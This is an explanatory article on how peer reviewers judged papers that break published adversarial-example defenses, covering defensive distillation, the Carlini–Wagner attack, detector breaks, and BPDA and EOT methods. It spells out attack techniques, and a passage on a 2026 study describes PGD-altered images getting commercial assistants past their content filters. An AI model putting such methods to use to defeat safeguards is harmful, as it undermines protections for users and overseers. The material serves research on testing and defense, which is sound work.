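# How peer review has received papers that break published adversarial defenses

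## What it means to break a published defense, and how reviewers judge such work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which change a model, its training or its inputs to try to make such attacks fail. A much smaller group of papers shows that published defenses do not work. Peer reviewers have judged these papers inconsistently. One was rejected in 2016 for limited novelty, and another won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2018. Much of the disagreement is about what a defense paper claims and what conferences ask their reviewers to reward.

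### Adversarial examples and threat models

In the standard example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then adds a faint pattern to the pixels, and the classifier outputs "gibbon", though a person can hardly tell the two pictures apart. The attacker's changes must be limited, because otherwise replacing the panda with a photograph of a gibbon would count as a successful attack.

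A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defense, because without one nobody can say what would refute the defense's claim. For images, the usual limit is an l_p bound, which caps the size of the change at a number ε (epsilon). In the most common version, l_∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255, the usual choice for the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to eight levels. The l_2 version caps the Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

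An attacker's knowledge matters as much as its capabilities. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker cannot and may have only the model's answers to queries. Carlini and colleagues tell defense authors to assume a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and queries do not reveal it. Fresh random noise for each input qualifies, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

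The same rules apply to the attacker's paper, which breaks a defense only if its attack succeeds under the conditions set in the defense paper. If a defense paper claims robustness to l_2 changes no larger than 1.5, an attack that needs a different kind of change may be useful research, but on Carlini and colleagues' account it is not a break, because the defense paper never claimed robustness to that kind of change.

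Researchers also dispute whether those conditions are worth studying. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, called most defense papers of the period studies of "abstract, toy games". Their example of a real attacker is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automated copyright filter. The attacker crops the picture or films a television screen, and viewers do not mind that the change is visible. Carlini and colleagues concede that the l_p setting is highly limited, but reply that a model that fails even there will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. This argument supports publishing breaks more than publishing defenses, because a defense that succeeds in the l_p setting may still fail against real attackers.

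### Robust accuracy, and why an attack can only bound it

What a defense paper usually offers as its result is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under attack. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its correct label and D for the measure of change. The true robust accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big].$$

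The term inside the brackets equals 1 if the model labels every allowed version of x correctly, and 0 if it mislabels even one. The expected value is the average over test pairs.

Accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network to imitate a robust network's answers using only clean CIFAR-10 images. It scored 81.32% on clean images, higher than the network it copied, but only 0.52% under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

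Nobody can compute the minimum by brute force. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take seventeen settings, the image has roughly 10 to the power 3,780 allowed versions. Researchers instead run an attack, which proposes one x′ for each x. If that x′ fools the model, the minimum is 0. If it does not, another x′ still might. The attack's score on each image is therefore at least as high as the true minimum, so the measured robust accuracy, which averages these scores, is an upper bound on the true one.

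Suppose a defended model correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 test images, and attack A finds changes that flip 50 of those 950. The paper reports a robust accuracy of 90% because the model still classifies 900 images correctly. Later, somebody else runs attack B within the same ε and flips all 950. The model hasn't changed, so its robust accuracy on those images was already 0% when the paper came out. The paper reported 90% because attack A was too weak to find the other changes.

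One successful attack can refute a claim of robustness, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing can't show this. They point out that a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an adversary would search for that failure. Some attacks refute a claim only in part. Lowering a defense's reported accuracy under attack from 60% to 55% corrects the figure but doesn't make the defense worthless. The people who built a defense normally also run the attacks in the paper, and they have every reason to hope the attacks fail, so reviewers who see a table of failed attacks have to guess how hard anybody tried.

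### PGD, gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a neural network uses gradients to find out how to adjust the parameters so that the error falls. PGD holds the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to find out how to adjust the image so that the error rises. Under an l_∞ bound each step is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y))\big),$$

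where L is the loss (the model's error on the correct label), α is a small step size, and Π is the projection that gives the method its name: it pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. The attacker repeats this tens or hundreds of times and checks whether the label has changed.

PGD depends on useful gradients, and a defense can spoil them without making the model more robust. Suppose the defense rounds every pixel to one of a few coarse levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. Adversarial images still exist, but the attack can't find them. This is called gradient masking, and "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security", which won a best paper award at ICML 2018, classified its types.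 An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it, for instance by computing gradients as if the rounding step were absent and then testing the resulting image on the complete defense. Carlini and colleagues also mention estimating the gradient from the model's outputs on queries and replacing the loss function.

An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defense under test. Carlini and colleagues regard any evaluation without one as fundamentally flawed. They argue that existing attacks with default settings were tuned for earlier defenses and may well fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. They also see no justification for testing against an attacker who does not know that the defense exists. Carlini and a co-author had once used this weak attacker themselves, but only to show that some defenses failed even against it. They later regretted not making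 that purpose explicit and discouraged other authors from citing the work to justify such tests.

The hard part of an adaptive attack is reading the defense closely enough to diagnose why PGD stalls on it. The attack itself is then often PGD with one component swapped, which causes trouble in review because it can look like a very small contribution.

### Which defenses have held up

As of 2026, two families of defenses have survived this kind of scrutiny, though both have drawbacks. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD against the model throughout training and teaches it to label the resulting images correctly. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard RobustBench with conventionally trained ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under a standard suite of four attacks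 at 8/255, while the best conventional model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes, the leading model reaches 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under attack at the tighter bound of 4/255, while the best conventional model reaches 91% on clean images. Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel matched architectures as closely as the published figures allowed, the average gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 12.01 to 7.59 percentage points. The figures for accuracy under attack are upper bounds, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

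With certified defenses, a verifier computes limits on the network's output across the whole allowed range instead of searching for a bad x′. If the lowest possible score for the correct class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can flip the label, even one found by a future attack. The share of images that pass is a lower bound on robust accuracy. In the best case, it nearly meets the upper bound found by attacks. One network that Melis and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 35.84% and an accuracy under attack of 36.69%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The adversarially trained network from which it learned did better under attack, at 41.99%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its time limit. Certification greatly reduces clean accuracy, which was 53.69% for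 the certified network. Even the specialised architecture with the highest certified accuracy in their comparison, 40.39%, classified only 54.84% of clean images correctly.

Neither family has made deployed systems safe from altered images. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD on publicly available image models and showed the resulting pictures to commercial assistants, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose parameters they could not see. In the tests that they scored systematically, on misidentifying people and slipping past content filters, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models. (Jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse, need scoring of a different kind.)

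### How conferences review papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which review full papers much as journals do in other fields, but on a fixed schedule. The three largest are ICML, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Reviewers and authors do not learn each other's identities. For its 2026 meeting, ICML required at least three good-quality reviews of every paper, overseen by an area chair, a senior researcher who handles a batch of submissions.

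Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives an overall score, currently from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) at both ICML and NeurIPS. The authors then reply in a rebuttal, and reviewers may change their scores. NeurIPS does not let authors revise the paper at this stage, but ICLR does. ICLR also lets any logged-in member of the public comment under their own name, so researchers whose defense was broken can respond to an attack paper while it is still under review. The area chair then writes a meta-review, which summarises the reviews and gives the reason for the decision. NeurIPS (2026), in its *Main Track Handbook*, tells area chairs to give more weight to the comments than to the scores, though an area chair who overrules a unanimous panel must justify the decision as thoroughly as in a full review. A handful of accepted papers later receive awards.

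Conferences have reviewers judge papers by roughly the same criteria. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, has them rate soundness, significance and novelty separately. ICML and NeurIPS also have them rate clarity, and call novelty "originality". Soundness is whether the evidence supports the claims. For an attack paper, that requires a faithful copy of the defense and an attack that stays within the defense's threat model. Attack papers have an advantage on soundness because a reader can check an adversarial image just by feeding it to the model.

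Breaks fit the significance criterion less easily. ICML asks whether other researchers are likely to use a paper's ideas or build on them, but much of a break's value lies in stopping researchers from building on the broken defense. The scoring scale may also count against a break, since both ICML and NeurIPS give "well-known results" as an example of what earns the lowest score. In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues cited seventeen papers to support their remark that most proposed defenses are soon found to have been poorly evaluated. A reviewer who knows this may see the next break as a well-known result, even if nobody knew that the particular defense could be broken.

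### Three senses of novelty

Novelty causes the most trouble because the word covers at least three things. A paper can introduce a new technique, such as an attack algorithm nobody had used before. It can report a new finding, such as that a defense reported at 90% is really at 0%. It can also offer new understanding by explaining why the defense looked strong, preferably in a way that lets readers predict which other defenses will fail for the same reason. Attack B in the worked example might be ordinary PGD with a different loss function. It would then contain hardly any new technique but a definite new finding, and how much understanding it offered would depend on whether the paper explained why attack A had stalled.

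Zhang and colleagues state that they deliberately used no new attack algorithm, because success with the simplest known method gives a lower bound on what a real attacker could do. A more sophisticated attack would have weakened their argument, but a reviewer who insists on new technique would still have to mark the paper down for lacking one.

The current rules do not support a reviewer who faults a paper for lacking an entirely new method. ICML and NeurIPS say originality does not require one, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. ICLR asks for new knowledge of value to the community. NeurIPS also asks reviewers who complain of a lack of novelty to cite the earlier work that already contains the idea. These are the 2026 rules, and reviewers in the older cases used earlier forms.

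Reviewers do not always follow the rules. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) links vague complaints about novelty to reviewers' overload and to papers outside their specialism. *How to constructively review a research paper*, an essay from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, says careful, methodical work is undervalued because hiring and promotion committees value cleverness, so venues that select for it gain prestige. The essay mentions the journal PLoS One, whose reviewers check correctness and leave readers to judge importance after publication, so a sound break would probably be accepted there.

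NeurIPS now has a contribution type called Negative Results. It spares attack papers one common complaint, since authors need not offer a fix for the problem they expose. But it sets a high bar for originality, and the result must "run counter to a popularly held understanding". Whether a broken defense qualifies depends on whose understanding counts. The defense's authors believed it worked, and so presumably did the reviewers who accepted it, while specialists in attacks may have expected it to fail from the start. Authors who foresee that objection can submit under the General type, which does not require a surprising result, but they must choose before review begins and cannot switch afterwards.

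### What counts as evidence of reception

The decision to accept or reject a paper is the plainest evidence of how reviewers received it, but also the crudest. It combines several opinions on several criteria into one result, and reviewers may reject a sound break because the paper is badly written. Decisions also don't reflect the breaks that researchers never wrote up because they expected a rejection.

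Published reviews are much more informative, but conferences differ in which ones they release. ICLR releases the reviews of every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones. NeurIPS and ICML release them for accepted papers, and for rejected papers only if the authors agree. Hostile reviews of attack papers are therefore easier to find at ICLR, and counting them across conferences would be misleading. Authors cannot see the final discussion between the reviewers and the area chair, so the argument that decided a case may appear only in the meta-review, or may not be published at all.

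Attack papers can go to security conferences, where breaking things is ordinary work, or to machine-learning conferences, so the venue matters when interpreting a decision. Acceptance at a security conference is weak evidence about attitudes at machine-learning conferences. An award shows that some committee thought very highly of one paper, but it is very little evidence of how the average attack paper fares. Authors also give accounts of their reviews in blog posts, talks and later papers. These are often the only source for rejections whose reviews never became public, but they come from people with a grievance, who choose which sentences of a review to repeat.

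## The attack on defensive distillation: rejected in 2016, published in 2017

In 2016 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), one of the leading computer-security conferences, published a defense called defensive distillation. Nicholas Carlini, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his adviser David Wagner broke it within months. A security conference rejected their main paper on the attack, and IEEE S&P published it in 2017.

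### How defensive distillation works

The last layer of a classifier converts raw scores, one for each class, into probabilities. The raw scores are the logits, and the function that converts them is the softmax. Distillation adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}},$$

where Z_i is the logit of class i. Ordinary networks use T = 1. A higher temperature pulls the probabilities closer together.

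Engineers first used distillation to compress networks. A large network labels the training data with its probabilities, and a small one learns from those "soft" labels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) kept both networks the same size. They trained the first at a high temperature, relabelled the training images with its probabilities, trained the second on those labels at the same temperature, and then set the temperature back to 1 for use. If a badly written 7 looks like a 1, its soft label might be 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", which trains the second network to avoid overconfident predictions.

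They expected the result to be less sensitive to small changes in the image. The derivative of a softmax output with respect to a pixel contains the factor 1/T, so a high temperature shrinks the derivative if the logits are fixed. They supposed that training would store this low sensitivity in the weights, so that it would remain when T returned to 1, but they said this needed further formal analysis.

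They took 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and tried to make the network misclassify every image as each of the nine wrong classes. Their attack, which Papernot and others had designed earlier, picks the most influential pixel values and sets them to an extreme, changing at most 112 values per image. On MNIST, it succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against the ordinary network and 0.45% against a network distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Distillation lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.37 percentage points and shrank the gradients by a factor of 10^30.

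Papernot and colleagues conceded that other existing attacks might do better and left them to future work. They were more confident that the defense would withstand an attacker who knew about it, writing that it was "not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack".

### Why the existing attacks stalled

The tiny gradients were a case of gradient masking. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, and the network compensates by making its logits about 100 times larger. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. When the temperature goes back to 1, the softmax receives these large logits undivided.

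Suppose an ordinary network, given an image of a 7, produces a logit of 5 for "7" and 1 for "1". With only these two classes, the softmax gives "1" a probability of about 0.018. If a distilled network produces logits of 500 and 100, that probability is e^−400, or about 10^−174. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10^−45, so the computer stores the probability, F, as zero. The gradient of F is then also zero, because with two classes it equals F(1 − F) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. An attack that follows this gradient stalls, as PGD does on a defense that rounds pixels.

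Raising the temperature divides all the logits by the same number. The largest logit stays the largest, so the distilled network gives each image the same label at T = 1 as at T = 100. An attacker can therefore compute gradients at T = 100, where they are usable, and then give the resulting image to the real network, which runs at T = 1.

Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in a short note from July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, dividing the logits by the temperature T before the softmax and making two other small changes. The attack then produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST digits, altering 36 pixels on average. It succeeded only 86% of the time against an ordinary network, though they warned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had adjusted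 the attack to suit distilled networks.

Vanishing gradients do not explain every failure. The original pixel-picking attack used the logits, where gradients do not vanish, and it still failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner traced this to a flaw in how it chooses pixels. It gives equal weight to a change in any logit, even for a class with no chance of being predicted, and larger logits make the flaw worse. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient, also failed, even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) had correctly reported in July, in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, that distillation resisted this method. But the method was designed for speed, so its failure was weak evidence of robustness.

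### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In the longer paper Carlini and Wagner built a general attack instead of repairing an old one. For an image x and a chosen wrong class t, it looks for a change δ that solves

$$\text{minimize}\;\; \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)\quad\text{such that}\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^n,$$

with

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big).$$

The first term is the size of the change. The second is the highest other logit minus the logit of t, so it falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer. With κ = 0, it stops falling once the two logits are equal, and the attack can then reduce the total only by making the change smaller. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the logit of t is higher by κ. The condition on the right keeps pixel values within their valid range.

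The constant c sets how much weight misclassification gets relative to the size of the change to the image. If c is close to zero, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged. If c is very large, gradient descent moves quickly towards the wrong label but does little to keep the image close to the original. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search to look for the smallest c that still produced the wrong label.

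A second reason to use logits is that a fixed c works well only if the two terms stay in proportion during the search. For one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was 2^−20 near the original image and 2^−1 at the nearest adversarial one, so a c large enough to start the search was hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions and found that cross-entropy, which earlier papers had suggested most often, was the worst. It needed changes about three times as large as the best loss did.

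Carlini and Wagner made three versions of the attack, each minimizing a different measure of change to the image: the number of altered pixels (l_0), the l_2 distance or the l_∞ distance. Each version made distilled networks give the chosen wrong label to every image tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation made the necessary changes larger, raising the average l_2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The l_0 version needed to alter an average of 19 pixels on MNIST, within the limit of 112 altered values that Papernot and colleagues had allowed.

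Two further experiments suggest that the result did not depend on one badly chosen setting. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the size of the change needed by the new l_2 attack barely correlated with temperature (−0.05). They also made adversarial images on an ordinary network, with κ set to 40, and tested them on a distilled one. Essentially all the images fooled it, although this attack uses no gradients from the defended network.

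### The rejection and the later publication

This account of the paper's reviews comes from a single source, *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, a blog post that Carlini, one of its authors, wrote six years later (Carlini, 2022). He writes that he and Wagner had planned to send the paper to AISec, a workshop on AI and security, because the attack was so simple that they did not find it impressive. After the workshop postponed its deadline, they noticed that a more respected venue, the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (Euro S&P), had a deadline only a few days later.

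Two reviews arrived before the rebuttal. Carlini kept neither, but as he remembers them, one was a single sentence saying roughly that this was not a security paper and belonged at a machine-learning venue, and the other said the paper was not interesting. In the final reviews, which came a month after the rebuttal and which Carlini quotes in part, reviewers wrote that the paper had "no real insights" and "limited novelty", lacked a clear motivation for studying the security of machine learning, and offered no "systematic approach" to measuring robustness. A few reviewers liked it, but Euro S&P rejected it.

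Carlini tells this as his own example of reviewers blundering, and he quotes only fragments, without the arguments around them. Still, the claim that the paper belonged elsewhere is weak on the public record alone, because security conferences had already published both attacks and defenses on the subject. Euro S&P published the pixel-picking attack on undefended neural networks at its 2016 meeting, and IEEE S&P published the defense that the paper broke.

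Carlini and Wagner published the paper at IEEE S&P in May 2017, one of 60 papers the conference accepted that year, according to Georgia Tech. The accepted text may differ slightly from the one rejected in 2016. A version from August 2016 defines the problem as causing any wrong label, while the published version requires a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. Carlini does not describe what they revised between submissions.

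Carlini writes that by 2022 the paper was the sixth most cited ever to appear at a computer-security conference. Zunnoor Fayyaz Awan later ranked it first in slides for a course at the Korean university KAIST. Carlini calls citations a terrible measure of impact, noting that the paper has more of them than the papers that introduced differential and linear cryptanalysis, which he considers about a hundred times more important. He attributes the citation count mostly to luck. The count probably also reflects the attack's use as a standard test for new defenses more than interest in whether defensive distillation works. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) still describes the Carlini–Wagner attacks only as "claimed to be successful" against defensive distillation, and gives the defense its own section because of its popularity.

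### Does simplicity count against a refutation?

The reviewers had reasonable grounds for criticising the technique. Researchers had been using optimisation to find adversarial examples for several years, and Carlini admits that he had not read the older work on attacking machine learning. He now thinks the attack was too complicated. It ran up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each of twenty values of c, and it used a change of variables to keep the pixels in range. Each refinement improved the results by about 5%. He says plain gradient descent would have worked well enough, and the later paper that introduced PGD used it.

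But a simple attack can refute a defense as well as a clever one can. Papernot and colleagues had reported an attack success rate below 1%, and an attack that succeeds every time refutes that figure however long it took to invent. A simple attack arguably does more damage because more people can carry it out, which is the reason Zhang and colleagues gave for using no new algorithm. Anyone who has read the distillation paper can divide the logits by a constant. A simple attack also gives reviewers less to check.

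The reviewers' objection would be stronger if it were about what readers learn. A small repair to one attack might expose only an accident of implementation, which the defense's designers could then fix. Papernot and colleagues did try to fix theirs, extending the method to deal with its numerical instabilities, according to the 2018 survey. The July note was open to that reply because it tested only one repaired attack on one dataset. The longer paper was much less so, because it explained why the earlier attacks had stalled and included a break that did not need the defended network's gradients. "No real insights" therefore seems wrong, even if the technique was ordinary.

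The complaint that the paper lacked a systematic approach is harder to dismiss, because an attack can only bound robustness, not measure it as the title suggests. Yet the August 2016 version already compared seven loss functions with three ways of keeping pixels in range, on 1,000 test cases. That was a more systematic search for a good attack than distillation had faced before. The dispute over novelty continued. ICML gave its 2018 award to another paper that broke defenses, but in 2020 reviewers again objected to a lack of novelty, this time in a paper that broke thirteen defenses.

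### Ten detectors at a workshop

By 2017, some researchers were trying to detect and reject adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They contacted the authors, but still had to rebuild seven of the ten because the code was not public.

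Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers: one who does not know that the detector exists, one who knows it completely, and one who knows the method but not the trained detector's parameters. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors had believed even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of images from older attacks. It caught 81% of images from the stronger attack, while rejecting 28% of ordinary images.

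All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker. Five gave no added robustness, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple datasets. For several detectors, the researchers treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class and combined the classifier and detector into one function, which the existing attack could then optimise. A detector that blurred the image first was even easier to break, because blurring is equivalent to one more layer of the network, so they attacked the network with that layer included.

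Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner found that the difference came from the blank border around the digits, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in natural images but usually not in adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared. The most resistant detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the answers varied. Their first attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then averaged the loss over many fixed copies of the randomised network and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times larger than without the defense, but were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

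These results also bear on the Euro S&P reviews. Carlini's dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), counts 14 defenses broken with the same optimisation framework: distillation, the ten detectors and three more. Readers learned something general from the method, however simple it is, because it kept working on new defenses with a different loss function.

The detector paper appeared at AISec, the workshop that Carlini and Wagner had first chosen for the distillation attack. This does not show that a larger conference had rejected it. They may again have thought their methods too simple for a larger conference, and the papers they examined may also have influenced the choice. According to their reference list, five of the seven were preprints and only one had appeared in the main programme of a conference. Most of the claims they refuted had therefore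 not yet passed peer review, so a conference had fewer of its own published papers to correct.

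## The obfuscated-gradients paper and its ICML 2018 award

In late January 2018, ICLR announced the papers accepted for its April conference, including 13 on defenses against adversarial examples. On 1 February, Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, posted a paper with Carlini and Wagner that claimed to break seven of these defenses. According to a *WIRED* article reposted by Mesin Belajar (2018), this was three days after the announcement, and some of the seven came from Google, Amazon and Stanford. In July, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the paper posted in February, won one of ICML's two best paper awards.

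### Which defenses fell and which held

The 13 papers did not all make the same kind of claim. Athalye and colleagues set aside two certified defenses and one that claimed robustness only to black-box attackers. They studied nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. (That makes twelve. The figure of 13 comes from the slides for Athalye and colleagues' ICML talk.)

Seven of the nine defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design necessarily deprives an attacker of useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat model in each defense's paper.

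The two defenses that were not broken both used adversarial training. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255, the usual limit). The other, cascade adversarial training, makes adversarial images on one network and adds them to the training data of a second. Its designers had reported only 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Madry's version scored over 70% at the same limit. Cascade training was therefore a weak defense, but its designers had tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack and reported what they found.

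The first version of the attack paper gave the count as seven of eight defenses. A later version added cascade adversarial training, which held, making the count seven of nine.

### Rounding and other steps without a usable gradient

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three types, according to what goes wrong when an attacker computes them. They call gradients "shattered" if they do not exist or are incorrect, either because a step in the defense is not differentiable or because of numerical errors. They attack such defenses with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A neural network's forward pass carries the input through the layers to an answer, and its backward pass works back through them to compute the gradient. BPDA leaves the defense intact on the forward pass and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

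The earlier pixel-rounding defense shows how this works. Suppose it rounds to one decimal place and one pixel has the value 0.62. The attacker may change that pixel by up to 0.05, and the classifier makes a mistake once the rounded value reaches 0.7. Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in the rounded value. Rounding has a slope of zero at 0.62, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the original pixel is 2 × 0 = 0, and PGD stalls.

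BPDA treats rounding as the identity function on the backward pass, with a slope of 1. The gradient becomes 2 × 1 = 2, so the attacker increases the pixel. With a step size of 0.02, the first step raises the pixel to 0.64, which still rounds to 0.6. The second raises it to 0.66, which rounds to 0.7, and the classifier misclassifies the image after a total change of 0.04. The slope of 1 is wrong at almost every point but right on average, because the rounded value rises by 0.1 whenever the pixel rises by 0.1.

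In general, let g be a preprocessing step that changes its input only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, and let f be the classifier behind it. The attacker approximates the gradient at an image x̂ by

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient of the classifier, taken at the image the classifier receives. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. A cruder attack would use the approximation on both passes and apply the real defense only to the finished image. Athalye and colleagues found that this cruder attack failed completely against one of the seven defenses and was many times less effective against another.

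The identity function does not suit every defense. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted the network to respond less linearly to its input because, according to an earlier theory, linearity causes adversarial examples. The encoding turns one number into ten, so the attacker needs a smooth function that approximates the encoding instead of the identity. With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a thermometer-encoded network on CIFAR-10 to 1% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

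Buckman and colleagues reported as their main result that combining the encoding with adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced a figure of about 80% against the original paper's attack, then reduced it to 20% with their own. Adversarial training without the encoding does considerably better than 20%. Athalye and colleagues attribute the difference to the training, which had taught the encoded network to resist a comparatively weak attack.

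Another of the papers tested five ways of altering an image before classification, including JPEG compression and "quilting", which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues used the identity approximation against four of the five. ImageNet accuracy fell to 0.5% for the strongest defense, with image changes a third as large as the smallest the defense paper had considered.

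Athalye and colleagues broke one of the seven defenses with an older method. Ma and colleagues had measured how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours inside the network, a quantity called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), and trained a detector to reject images with unusual values. An attacker who tries to lower the LID score by gradient descent gets stuck, because the gradient treats the current neighbours as fixed although the best ones change as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, as Carlini and Wagner had done with a large κ against distillation. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as normal.

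### Defenses that use randomness

A defense can also alter the image or the network at random each time it runs. The gradient then changes between runs, so an attacker who computes it only once gets a direction that may not work on the next run. One of the ICLR defenses rescaled each 299-pixel-wide image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position.

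Against such defenses, the attacker can optimise the average result over all the random choices. Athalye had introduced this method, expectation over transformation (EOT), with other co-authors in 2017. If t is one transformation drawn from the distribution T, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

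The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker estimates this gradient by drawing k transformations at each step, computing a gradient for each and taking the mean. The attacker has to know how the defense picks transformations at random, but not which one it will pick next.

The designers of the resizing defense had tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which left the classifier with an accuracy of 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a sample of the 12,528 combinations at each step, which avoids the slow process of going through them all. With it, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0%, counting an image as a success only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten trials.

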